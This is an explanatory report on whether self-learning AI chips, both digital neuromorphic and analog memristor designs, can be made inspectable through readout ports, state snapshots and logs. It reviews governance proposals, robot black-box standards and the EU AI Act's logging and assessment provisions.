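# Requiring readout ports, state snapshots and logs in self-learning AI hardware

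## What is self-learning hardware, and why can its knowledge be hard to copy out?

Self-learning hardware is computer hardware that changes its own parameters while in use, through learning circuits on the chip. Most AI chips instead run a neural network that was trained elsewhere and does not change. A chip that keeps learning after it is sold gradually becomes different from what its maker tested. In some designs, the new knowledge is stored in physical properties of the circuits, so there may be no file to ask for. This is a problem for an inspector, meaning any outside party entitled to examine the chip, such as a regulator, an auditor or an accident investigator. One possible remedy is to allow such a chip into service only if its internal state can be read through a readout port, a state snapshot or a log. How sensible this requirement is depends heavily on the kind of chip.

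### From a fixed file to a changing synapse

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, joined by connections that each have a learned strength, called a weight. With an ordinary accelerator (a chip built to run neural networks fast), engineers train the weights on other machines, save them in a file and load the file onto the chip. *Hypnos* (Guedes, Apolinario and Frenkel, 2026) calls this pattern "train-then-deploy". Compiling a model for Google's Edge TPU accelerator locks its weights, so training on the device cannot alter them (Coral, *Retrain a classification model on-device with backpropagation*). Developers who want some adaptation can cut off the network's last layer, retrain it on the ordinary processor next to the accelerator and save the result as a new model file. An inspector who obtains the file has everything the network learned.

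Learning circuits on the chip break that link between file and behaviour. They are best known from neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons and the connections between them (synapses) and usually communicate by brief pulses called spikes. Oliver Rhodes, interviewed in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026), describes two principles behind these chips: a neuron that receives no spike does nothing, and memory is spread across the connections instead of held in a separate store.

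A single synapse is enough to show how such a chip learns. Intel publishes a tutorial for its Loihi research chips in which one neuron feeds another through one connection, under a rule that depends on the timing of spikes. The chip keeps a "trace" for each neuron, a number that jumps when the neuron fires and then decays exponentially. The tutorial sets the decay constant to 10 time steps and the learning rate to 1. Suppose that the weight starts at 50 and that each spike raises its neuron's trace by 1. The sending neuron fires at step 0. Its trace goes to 1 and the weight stays at 50. The receiving neuron fires at step 5, when the sender's trace has fallen to e^(−5/10), or about 0.61, and the rule adds that amount to the weight, which becomes 50.61. Had the receiver fired first, the weight would have dropped to 49.39. (These are idealised figures; a chip with whole-number weights has to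 round.)

In this example, the weight now differs from the one the manufacturer shipped, even though nobody loaded a file. Between the two spikes the weight still reads 50, but the chip will respond differently to the next spike because the trace is no longer zero. For inspection, a chip's state is everything inside it that affects its future behaviour: weights, learning variables such as traces, and the momentary condition of the neurons. Intel gives each Loihi synapse access to five traces, two for the sending side and three for the receiving side.

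### Three kinds of chip under one name

Debate about "neuromorphic" or "brain-like" hardware tends to merge chips that pose quite different problems.

Digital self-learning chips, such as Intel's Loihi 2 and BrainChip's Akida AKD1000, hold each weight as an exact number in memory. *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics* (2026) describes the AKD1000 as a commercial chip that can update its synapses on the device by a spike-timing rule. According to BrainChip's *Akida user guide*, only the last layer of a network can learn, and that layer's weights are single bits. The guide also describes saving a model to a file, reloading it and resuming the learning. The knowledge in a chip like this changes with use, but it can still be copied exactly.

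Mixed-signal and analog chips compute with voltages and currents, and many of them hold a weight as a physical quantity. In analog in-memory computing, the memory array that stores the weights also does the arithmetic. Its cells may be memristors, devices whose electrical conductance can be set and then persists. Conductance cannot be negative, so designers commonly use two devices per weight. *Local learning with imperfect analog synapses* (2026) gives the standard form, W = s(G⁺ − G⁻), where G⁺ and G⁻ are the two conductances and s is a system-wide scaling factor. Conductances of 12 and 7 units give a weight of 5s, and so do conductances of 20 and 15. Although the weights are equal, the two pairs may well respond differently to the next learning pulse, because memristors switch in nonlinear and asymmetric ways. A list of weights therefore omits part of the chip's state. Some chips combine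 analog and digital storage. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) lists ordinary digital memory for BrainScaleS-2, a research platform from Heidelberg University, alongside analog neuron circuits and analog parameter storage.

Most chips labelled neuromorphic do not learn in use. Engineers train a model on conventional hardware and then deploy it on the chip, which, as Katti and colleagues point out, keeps the chip simple and lets developers use mature software. If the chip is digital, an inspector can examine the ordinary weight file. If it is analog, the circuits only approximate the intended values in that file.

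The label "neuromorphic" is a poor guide to what a rule should cover. A requirement for "neuromorphic chips" would cover many devices whose weights never change. It would also exclude Hypnos, which has no spiking neurons but pairs a fairly conventional processor with a small learning circuit.

### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton named the extreme case "mortal computation" in a 2022 paper on a training method called the forward-forward algorithm. Conventional computing separates software from hardware, so the same weights run on any copy of the machine. Hinton calls the knowledge in those weights immortal because it outlives each machine. A learning procedure could instead exploit the unknown peculiarities of the one piece of hardware it runs on. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) quotes Hinton as writing that the parameters would then be "only useful for that specific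 hardware instance". The computation would be mortal because "it dies with the hardware". Hinton's motive was to save energy. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) cites his argument that mortal computation may be the only way to run a trillion-parameter network on a few watts, provided that somebody finds a learning procedure that works efficiently in hardware whose precise details are unknown.

Ororbia and Friston (2023) extend the idea from chips to living things in *Mortal Computation*. They hold that intelligent behaviour is closely tied to a system's effort to keep itself in existence. They base this account on the free energy principle, the theory that organisms persist by continually improving their predictions of their surroundings. They too expect energy savings, since a system that computes where it stores its knowledge need not keep moving weights to and from a separate memory.

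Kleiner notes that Hinton's text can be read in two ways. A mortal computation could be an ordinary computation that an outside programmer does not fully know, or it could go beyond what the standard mathematical model of a computer describes. The first reading is the useful one for inspection, because an outsider might be able to measure what they do not yet know.

Under the definition, the parameters are of no use elsewhere, but they can still be readable. An engineer with suitable access could measure and record every conductance in a memristor array, but another chip loaded with the same values would behave differently. A readout port therefore addresses the difficulty of reading the parameters, not the difficulty of copying what the chip has learned.

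### Why learned values fit one chip

Knowledge learned on one analog chip can be hard to copy to another because of device mismatch, the small manufacturing differences that make nominally identical circuits behave differently. *A Neuromodulable Current-Mode Silicon Neuron for Robust and Adaptive Neuromorphic Systems* (2025) reports that, at the very low currents of its nominal spiking settings, firing frequency varied by 36% (standard deviation relative to the mean) across copies of one neuron circuit, and a few copies fired in a different pattern altogether. Larger currents made the copies much more alike but used more energy, which reduces the low-power advantage that makes analog hardware attractive.

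Learning on the chip compensates for such differences across every synapse at once, without anyone having to know them. In an invented example, a synapse should multiply its input by 0.6, but its circuit delivers only 80% of the stored value. Training based on the chip's actual output will raise the stored value to 0.75, since 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. If 0.75 is then copied into a second chip whose circuit delivers 110%, the effective weight there is 0.825, more than a third too strong. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) counts this compensation as an advantage of training on the physical array, where the learned weights absorb fixed offset and gain errors, along with the effects of stray current paths.

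*Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) concludes that engineers must train, or at least fine-tune, an analog network on the system that will run it. They cannot just train it once and copy its weights from one device to the next.

Even then, the stored analog values may drift, meaning that they change over time without any learning, and this may force periodic retraining or recalibration. With enough time, an engineer can characterise mismatch, which is fixed at manufacture, but drift makes even an accurate measurement go out of date. Drift also blurs the definition of self-learning. Ulmann and colleagues want analog accelerators that calibrate themselves, including by continual learning on the device. Such a chip would alter its own parameters in service even if its owner wanted no new behaviour from it.

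### How far such chips had come by 2026

*Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (Hajizada, Rager and colleagues, 2026) describes the most fully documented case, a modest one. The chip learned to recognise 40 categories of household and office objects from video, one frame at a time, without storing old examples. A conventional, pre-trained network on a separate graphics processor turns each frame into a list of 1,280 numbers. Loihi 2 compares this list with stored lists called prototypes, each held in the input weights of one neuron, and the closest prototype determines the answer.

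The learning rule that the researchers designed is

Δw = α(r·x − |r|·y·w),

where x is the input, w the prototype's weights, y the similarity between them, α the learning rate and r the feedback (+1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, 0 for every prototype that did not win). The first term moves the prototype towards the input or away from it. The second keeps its length in check. For an unused neuron, w and y are zero and α and r are 1, so the rule reduces to Δw = x: the neuron simply copies the input.

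Only that copying step ran on the chip. Because of software limits, the deployed version wrote each prototype once and then froze it. After a wrong answer, it added a new prototype instead of correcting an old one. The full adaptive rule ran only in simulation, where it needed about half as many prototypes.

The efficiency gain was still large. One step of prediction and learning took 0.33 milliseconds and 0.05 millijoules, excluding the network that prepares the frames. A conventional method that rehearses stored samples used 341 times as much energy on an Nvidia Jetson graphics processor. Final accuracy was 90.0%, compared with 90.8% for the rehearsal method and 96.2% for the best conventional method tested.

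This is close to the easiest case for an inspector, because the weights are 8-bit numbers, runs are reproducible bit for bit, and the chip learns in use by adding fixed entries to a list. But the table that links each prototype to a category name is stored on the host computer, so a perfect copy of the chip's memory would yield up to 300 unlabelled lists of numbers.

Hajizada, Neumeier and colleagues (2026), in *CLANE*, put the whole pipeline on a single Loihi 2 chip, including the network that prepares the input. After conventional training on 38 human actions, the system learned 12 new ones and reached 70.4% accuracy, again with prototypes that never changed once written. Outside spiking hardware, Guedes and colleagues find that learning sample by sample, entirely on the chip, has reached only the scale of a handwritten-character collection with 1,623 classes. The platforms that handle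 real images do part of their learning later, in batches. In Guedes and colleagues' own system, a "smart charger" does the heavy retraining while the device is plugged in overnight, so some of the learning happens outside the device that a rule would cover.

Self-learning hardware has far more capacity than demonstrations of learning have used. Intel's Hala Point system, built from 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, has room for 128 billion synapses, while the object-recognition experiment used 384,000 learning synapses (1,280 inputs times 300 prototypes). Analog learners are further behind. *Local learning with imperfect analog synapses* models its network instead of building it, using each of a limited pool of measured devices many times. Analog devices also wear out. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* puts the endurance of its memristors at roughly a million to a billion write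 cycles, and a device rewritten once a second would reach the lower figure in under twelve days. Self-learning chips with extensive knowledge that is bound to their own circuits are still mostly a prospect.

### Port, snapshot and log

A rule could ask for any of three features, and they are not interchangeable.

A readout port is a physical or logical interface through which an outside party can measure a chip's internal state. It only provides access. A chip could have a port that nobody uses, or one that reaches the weights but not the traces.

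A state snapshot is a copy of the state, or of a defined part of it, taken at one moment. How that part is defined matters. In the two-neuron example, a snapshot of the weight alone at step 3 would show 50 but miss the trace that is about to change it. A snapshot also doesn't show how a chip reached its current state, since two chips can arrive at the same weights by different routes.

A log is a record of events or changes over time. For the same synapse, it might contain two spikes, at steps 0 and 5, and a weight change of 0.61. An investigator needs a log to find out when a chip began to misbehave and after what input. On a digital chip with reproducible arithmetic, the investigator could in principle recompute any later state from a full starting snapshot and a complete log of inputs. On an analog chip, the same log would record the programming pulses that the controller sent, but the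 investigator would still need to measure the resulting conductances, and their drift since, through a port.

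## Who has proposed that such hardware be inspectable, and what would they require?

Nobody seems to have proposed requiring readout ports, state snapshots and logs together in self-learning chips. The closest proposal is for protected logs in neuromorphic chips, but it doesn't specify what the logs would contain or who would read them. A much more detailed scheme for taking snapshots exists for data-centre chips. Roboticists have drafted a standard for logs, but it has no field for learned weights. An argument for such a rule has to draw on all of this work, and some of it doesn't suit self-learning chips well.

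### Three assumptions that neuromorphic chips may break

Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) argue in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* that AI regulation rests on assumptions about hardware that are untrue of neuromorphic chips. They list three of these assumptions in a table.

Regulators roughly measure a model's risk by the amount of computing used to train it, and the EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A chip that works by sparse spikes may perform few such operations, so Kashif and colleagues call these thresholds inapplicable. Auditors also expect weights to stay fixed long enough to examine. On a chip with learning circuits the weights keep changing, and the table lists the consequence as "audit and certification become obsolete". Data rules are written for systems that finish training before use, on datasets the developer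 can declare. A chip that learns from whatever its sensors pick up has no such dataset, which makes consent and bias hard to track.

Kashif and colleagues suggest that future systems should contain "embedded governance primitives", meaning oversight features built into the hardware. Their examples are secure enclaves for audit logs, "federated traceability mechanisms" and hardwired limits on energy use. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a processor whose contents the rest of the system cannot read or alter, so a log stored there would be well protected. They do not specify which events the log should record, how long the chip should keep those records or who would have the right to open the log.

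Their suggestion covers neuromorphic systems in general, and they worry most about medical devices and autonomous vehicles. They list it among "potential governance directions" to explore, rather than as a requirement. The only thing they say regulators "can require" is a published figure for the energy that accelerators for small devices use per output. They also sketch a running figure for the share of weights that have recently changed, which a chip could log without exporting the weights.

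### How well the diagnosis holds up

Kashif and colleagues draw part of their evidence from IBM's NorthPole, a digital processor that keeps its memory next to its computing units and does not learn in use. In the benchmark they cite, sixteen NorthPole cards ran a 3-billion-parameter language model, with every weight rounded to 4 bits, and produced 28,356 tokens (word fragments) a second at 42 watts per card. The system produced about 73 times as much output per unit of energy as Nvidia's H100 graphics processor, although it handled 28 requests at a time and the H100 handled one.

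The model was trained before it was loaded onto the cards, and its weights never changed, so an inspector could have asked IBM for the weights file. The benchmark therefore doesn't support the statement for which Kashif and colleagues cite it, that neuromorphic systems rely on continuous learning and update in real time. It also doesn't show a chip falling below a compute threshold, because the thresholds count operations used in training and the benchmark measured only the running of a trained model. It does support their case for publishing energy figures.

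The table also generalises from the minority of neuromorphic chips that learn while in use. Some of these chips support only particular kinds of learning, such as rules based on spike timing, according to the survey *Continual Learning with Neuromorphic Computing* (2024).

Kashif and colleagues claim that on-chip updates are "inherently difficult to record, freeze, or reproduce", which is their most important claim for a readout rule. They support it with Intel's 2018 paper on the first Loihi, a digital chip, but runs on its successor, Loihi 2, are reproducible bit for bit.

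BrainScaleS-2, the Heidelberg platform, is a harder test because its neurons are analog. *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) describes software that copies the learned weights back to the host computer after training on the chip. The processor that runs the learning rule can also write a trace of its work into memory, and an attached memory chip gives enough room for "extensive logging of whole learning processes". Recording was possible because engineers had designed for it. But BrainScaleS-2 is a laboratory platform that has a host computer beside the chip and keeps its weights in digital memory, and a cheap sensor with memristor weights might lack both advantages.

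The diagnosis therefore applies to fewer chips than the table suggests. The argument still holds for chips that learn after certification, because their certificates describe weights they no longer have. Kashif and colleagues also propose sorting architectures by whether their weights are static, change through continuous learning or change through analog state. A rule based on that sorting would correctly exclude NorthPole.

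### Random snapshots in data centres

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, works out the mechanics of a snapshot requirement in far more detail, though for a different purpose. (Chinchilla is a large language model.) The aim is to let governments check that nobody has used a large stock of data-centre chips to train a model in breach of agreed rules. Shavit assumes an owner who would cheat if the cheating could stay hidden. The scheme runs as follows:

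1. At every tick of its clock, the chip has a small chance of interrupting its own work. The timing has to be random, because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.
2. The chip pauses and sends a copy of the weights in its memory to the ordinary processor beside it, which saves them in storage that the owner controls. A large model occupies many chips, so each copy covers only a piece of it.
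3. The chip's firmware (its built-in control software) computes a hash of the copy, a short digital fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the data changes. It stores the hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
4. Inspectors later pick chips at random from a register of owners. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of physical tampering and read the stored hashes.
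5. For each hash, the owner must account for the weights behind it, with a record of the training data, settings and intermediate versions that produced them.
6. The two sides test that record by re-running selected stretches of the training on machines that both trust. The inspectors learn whether the results match without seeing the owner's data.

The chips covered by the scheme would run only firmware signed by their manufacturer, and manufacturers would sign only versions that take the snapshots, so owners would find it hard to refuse. But Shavit has to exempt some chips, because nobody can reliably tell neural network training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Governments would have to press owners to enrol more of their chips over time.

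In a worked example, Shavit uses an average of one snapshot every ten days and a window of 30 days. Because the timing is random, the number of snapshots follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of none in T days is e^(−fT), where f is the average number per day. Here fT = 0.1 × 30 = 3, so the chance of at least one snapshot is 1 − e^(−3), or about 95%.

Missing one chip in twenty hardly matters for Shavit's purpose, because a big training run uses many chips and inspectors need to catch only one. If a forbidden run uses a tenth of an owner's large stock for the full 30 days, a randomly chosen chip has a 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 chance of holding an incriminating snapshot. The chance that none of n randomly chosen chips holds one is 0.905ⁿ, which falls below 10% once n reaches 24.

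The same arithmetic is much less favorable for self-learning devices in service. If 24 hospital robots have each learned from different wards, clean snapshots from 23 of them reveal little about the last. The snapshots may also be too old to be useful. At 0.1 snapshots a day, the latest one will on average be ten days old when an accident happens. For a 95% chance of having a snapshot from the hour before the accident, a chip would need about 72 a day, which is 720 times the rate in Shavit's example.

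Other parts of the scheme also assume a digital chip in a data centre. An exact hash doesn't work if the weights read out slightly differently each time, as analog weights do. Re-running the training requires the training data, which a small device may never have stored. Shavit would like owners to commit to their data before training starts, since that makes a false record harder to construct. But nobody knows the data ahead of time in online learning, which is how a self-learning chip always learns, and Shavit notes that it is not obvious how to make the commitment in that case.

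Shavit also objects in principle to extending such enforcement to personal computers, calling the surveillance required "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Many self-learning chips are meant for wearables, vehicles and household robots, so anyone who applies the method to these chips has to answer that objection.

### Signed measurements and a feasibility check

Shavit wants inspectors to examine chips physically because an owner with unlimited access can defeat a chip's built-in protections and forge its reports. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines more closely how to make such reports trustworthy. It came out of a workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

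In the design they describe, a security module on the chip generates a pair of cryptographic keys. The inspector receives the public key in advance, and the private key never leaves the chip. The chip measures some aspect of its activity and signs the result with the private key. The inspector then uses the public key to confirm that the result came from that chip and has not been altered. This works only if the owner cannot extract the private key. O'Gara and colleagues point out that most chip security protects users from outsiders, whereas here the user may be the attacker.

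The chip would mainly sign measurements of the amount and type of its work, such as the number of clock cycles or whether the workload looks like AI training. The most ambitious version would prove that a developer had run a particular safety test or avoided a particular dataset. O'Gara and colleagues want auditors to be able to evaluate a model "without direct access to model weights", so signed measurements would partly substitute for readout. Signing a readout log would also be useful, because the signature would tie the log to one physical chip.

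Kashif and colleagues cite this work for their governance primitives, but its intended targets are very different. O'Gara and colleagues want to focus on the few frontier developers, who may use more than 100,000 top-end chips at once, and to monitor only the highest-risk hardware. They describe the mechanisms as tools that developers and governments can "choose to use (or not use)". But they warn against fitting mechanisms too closely to today's most common chips, which leaves room for unusual designs.

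They also recall the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a back door that let government agencies access voice messages once they had shown their authority to do so. The government wanted the chip used in telecommunications systems, but it was not widely adopted because of objections over privacy and over weaknesses that could lead to leaks. A mandatory readout port would face the same objections.

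Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, asks which of these ideas engineers could build. Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms by whether they monitor, verify or enforce, and rates each on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari rates physical inspection as currently deployable. Proof of training, which includes Shavit's snapshots, is rated "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari gives the same rating to secure enclaves that could prove to a regulator what an AI accelerator has been doing.

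Ansari also cites tests that have repeatedly found flaws in the enclaves of small embedded processors. This is a difficulty for Kashif and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with devices of roughly this kind.

Ansari's taxonomy largely excludes neuromorphic, quantum and optical computing. On neuromorphic chips, Ansari refers readers to Kashif and colleagues. They in turn refer readers to O'Gara and colleagues, who write about data centres. None of them specifies an inspection feature for a chip that learns in use.

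Ansari advises legislators to fund research on immature mechanisms and not to write rules that assume those mechanisms already exist, because unenforceable mandates damage a regulator's credibility. This warning applies fully to an analog array that has no circuits for measuring its own weights, but less to a digital chip such as BrainChip's Akida, whose users can already save a model to a file and resume learning from it.

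### Black boxes for robots

Robotics has a precedent for records kept by machines that work among the public. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. The recorder would continuously store sensor data and "relevant internal status data" so that investigators could find out how and why a robot had caused an accident.

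Proposals have varied in how much internal data they would record. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposed that the recorder capture each successive state of a robot's ethical reasoning in the moments before an accident, with the expectation that this would show exactly why the robot had decided wrongly. That expectation is reasonable for a module that works through explicit rules, but much less so for a network whose "reasoning" consists of thousands of changing weights.

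Storage is limited, so new records overwrite old ones. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) reports that existing aircraft recorders typically hold 17 to 25 hours of data, and car recorders as little as 30 seconds. Short recordings are enough for machines whose control rules stay the same. But a self-learning chip might have learned a harmful response months before it caused an accident, and a recorder of this type would have overwritten the data from that time.

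*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft open standard. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour. The draft defines fields for motor commands, touch sensors, camera images, battery level and more, including a code for each decision with the reason for it. Almost all of the fields are optional, and among the operational fields the draft requires only the robot's clock time and a checksum (a number for detecting corrupted data).

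The draft has no field for learned weights, but a manufacturer could put them in one of the fields it leaves free. The Loihi 2 object-recognition experiment had 384,000 learning synapses. At 8 bits each, they would take 768,000 characters in hexadecimal. The draft allows a record of almost 100 million characters, so the format could hold a snapshot of a chip with that many learning synapses.

Winfield and colleagues consider it irresponsible to deploy a social robot without a recorder, and they hope regulators will eventually require one. According to the University of Oxford's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*, the project has presented its case to experts and policymakers, including a UK all-party parliamentary group. Such groups are informal and cannot make law.

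IEEE (2021), the engineers' professional body, already has a related voluntary standard in force, IEEE 7001-2021, which sets "measurable, testable levels of transparency" for autonomous systems. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* notes that it covers software such as chatbots as well as physical machines. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* uses driverless cars to illustrate why the standard is needed. Investigators could tell from the cars' simple recorders what had gone wrong but not why, and in many cases they had the data only because someone had volunteered it.

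*IEEE P7001* (2021), an account of the draft by people who worked on it, explains the levels, which run from 0 to 5 and are set separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. For investigators of robot accidents, level 1 requires a recording device, level 2 a purpose-built data logger and level 3 a logger that follows an existing standard. Level 4 adds the reasons for high-level decisions, which requires access to parts of the control system that outsiders cannot normally reach. Level 4 is closer to readout than anything else in the robotics work, although a logged reason is an interpretation of the state rather than a copy.

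A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for any one group, and level 1 for users is a manual, so a self-learning robot could comply with a manual and no recorder. The drafters warned that a bare statement of compliance would be misleading, and expected an ethical risk assessment to determine the right level for each product. They also listed continually learning systems among those in which transparency "might be very difficult to design in", and acknowledged that transparency is in tension with security, where secrecy is often the first line of defence.

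### No deployment condition found

No bill, standard or official paper has turned up that would make readout a condition of deploying a self-learning chip. A search for US bills on neuromorphic chips found only general AI measures, such as *S. 3952* (2026), which four US senators introduced that February to establish AI standards. None of these bills appears to require readout. The search did not cover drafts from the EU, the UK, China or the standards bodies, any of which could contain such a condition.

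## What do existing laws and standards already demand?

No major EU or US law on AI, machinery, connected products or cars requires a copy of a chip's learned weights. Several require logs, and the EU's AI Act gives some assessors a right to see a model's parameters as a last resort. But nearly all the recording duties cover events such as inputs, errors and human interventions, not the learned state itself, so a self-learning chip could satisfy them even if its weights were unreadable.

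### Which products the AI Act covers, and when

The AI Act regulates AI systems, not chips. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, among other things, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). A product that learns in use therefore falls within the Act. The heavier duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some are stand-alone systems in listed fields such as recruitment, education and biometrics. Others are embedded in regulated products such as medical devices and toys, usually as safety components.

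These duties have not started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Its preamble attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national arrangements for assessment.

Some products will have longer to comply. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a maker that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties until the design changes significantly. The Act doesn't specify whether learning counts as a design change. Learning probably doesn't count, since the learning circuit is part of the design and stays the same. A self-learning product launched in early 2027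 might then stay outside the high-risk rules for as long as its maker sold it, unless it was intended for use by public authorities, in which case it would have to comply by August 2030.

Most of the Act does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which are on a separate list of products, and the 2026 amendments moved machinery to that list too. Kashif and colleagues worried most about medical devices and autonomous vehicles. Of these two, the Act's logging article directly covers only medical devices.

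A company that sells only the chip is not normally the "provider", the Act's term for the business that puts the finished system on the market under its own name. But Article 25(4) affects chip makers indirectly, because it requires a provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information, capabilities and technical access the provider needs to comply. The European Union's amendments made breaching this duty punishable by a fine. If compliance ever depended on reading a chip's weights, a device maker could use this clause to insist on a readout port.

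### Event logs under Article 12

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to allow the "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the product after sale, and helping the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result, but the list does not include the weights that produced the match.

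Article 12 comes closest to covering the learned state where it refers to "substantial modification". This means a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A self-learning chip can change in this way without anyone touching the device.

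Suppose a wearable heart monitor learns its wearer's normal rhythm. The wearer keeps dismissing alarms, and the chip gradually learns to treat a dangerous rhythm as normal. Article 12 would plausibly require the monitor to record the dismissals, and perhaps the falling number of alarms, because they help reveal the change. It would not require the monitor to record the weights that now encode the mistake.

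*Article 19 Automatically generated logs*, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The provider of a wearable that stores its logs on board and never uploads them may therefore have nothing to keep. Organisations that use high-risk systems have a similar duty, but the wearer would not, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system privately.

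Six months of logs may also be too little for a chip that has been learning for years, because without a snapshot, an investigator cannot recompute the weights from a log that starts partway through.

### Learning that the maker planned for

Before selling a system, the provider must write technical documentation that shows compliance, and must keep it up to date (Article 11). Annex IV lists the contents, which include the hardware on which the system will run, the general logic of its algorithms, the main design choices and the test results. These describe the product as designed, not the state of any one unit. The documentation must also describe relevant changes "made by the provider" over the system's life, but a chip's own learning is not obviously such a change.

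The documentation matters more for self-learning chips because of Article 43(4). As the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, the article requires a new conformity assessment after any substantial modification, even if the system stays with the same user. But for systems that continue to learn, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Some medical-device and aviation rules also set limits on learning in advance, or forbid learning after approval.

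The exception addresses part of Kashif and colleagues' complaint that certificates become obsolete when weights change, because a certificate can cover a range of permitted learning instead of one set of weights. But someone must still be able to tell whether a particular chip has stayed within that range, and how hard that is depends on what the maker promised.

If the provider promises in its documentation that accuracy on a standard test will stay above 95%, an inspector can run the test without access to the weights. If the provider promises that only the last layer of the network will ever change, as on BrainChip's Akida, a behavioural test would be weak evidence. On a digital chip, reading the other layers and comparing their hashes with those of the original file would establish whether they had changed. Annex IV requires the provider to describe the technical solutions that keep the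 system compliant as it changes, but does not require readout to be one of them.

The European Commission's *Article 15* includes a design duty specific to systems that keep learning. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. The heart monitor in the earlier example carries this risk because fewer alarms lead to fewer corrections, and the lack of corrections reinforces the chip's error. A maker could meet the duty without recording the weights, either by limiting how far they can move or by letting the chip learn only from examples that a clinician has labelled.

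The same article requires protection against attacks on confidentiality and against attempts to corrupt training data. A provider could cite this as a reason to expose as little of the learned state as possible.

### A right to parameters without a way to read them

One provision of the Act, Annex VII, point 4.5, covers access to the weights themselves. It applies to notified bodies, the independent assessors that governments designate to check certain products. If a notified body has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking a system and found them insufficient, it can make a reasoned request for access to the trained model, including its relevant parameters. The European Union's amendments keep this point in force for AI embedded in regulated products.

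Many systems will never face such a request, because providers of stand-alone high-risk systems outside biometrics generally assess themselves, without a notified body. The power to make the request is part of the assessment process and does not give an accident investigator a general right to examine a chip years later.

More fundamentally, point 4.5 grants a right of access but doesn't oblige a designer to add the circuits that access may require. The provider of a digital chip could hand over a file. The provider of a memristor array without measuring circuits could supply only the values it had meant to program, which may differ from what the array now holds. A notified body might refuse a certificate because it could not complete its check, but the Act does not settle this.

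The 2026 amendments also created codes for the kinds of AI that a notified body is competent to assess. One code covers "AI systems that learn from their environment", so self-learning products have a recognised class of assessor but no prescribed method of assessment.

### What the draft logging standards would add

Article 12 is short, and most companies will rely on technical standards for the details. Standards are voluntary, but once the Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Two drafts deal with logging, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, which builds on the international draft and ties it to Article 12.

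The November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, listed under CEN, the European standards committee, as *Artificial intelligence* (2025), mentions snapshots explicitly. AI logs "can include" captures of a system's condition at one moment, "such as memory usage, model state or active components". This wording makes snapshots optional, because standards use "shall" for requirements. The draft's "shall" clauses on design cover events related to inputs or outputs, and events that the system's components or controllers cause or observe. The organisation chooses the relevant events according to risk.

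According to the German engineering association VDE's summary in *EU AI Act* (2025), logs must capture details of errors, the steps taken to handle them, and context such as times and component identifiers. The summary does not include learned parameters. The draft lists "model drift" among the triggers for logging, but that term usually means that a model's predictions get worse as conditions change, not that stored analog values shift.

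A maker can also argue that logging more would be impractical. It must "explain and justify" limits on memory, storage and processing power in the technical documentation. It could explain that its sensor has no space for repeated copies of the weights, and still comply.

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 draft of the European standard prEN 18229-1, defines an event much more broadly, as any change of state or any change in a given set of circumstances. Read literally, this definition covers every weight update. But the provider decides which events to log by analysing hazards, and the draft's general examples cover changes in sensor values, accuracy, resource use, security status and data quality, but not weight changes.

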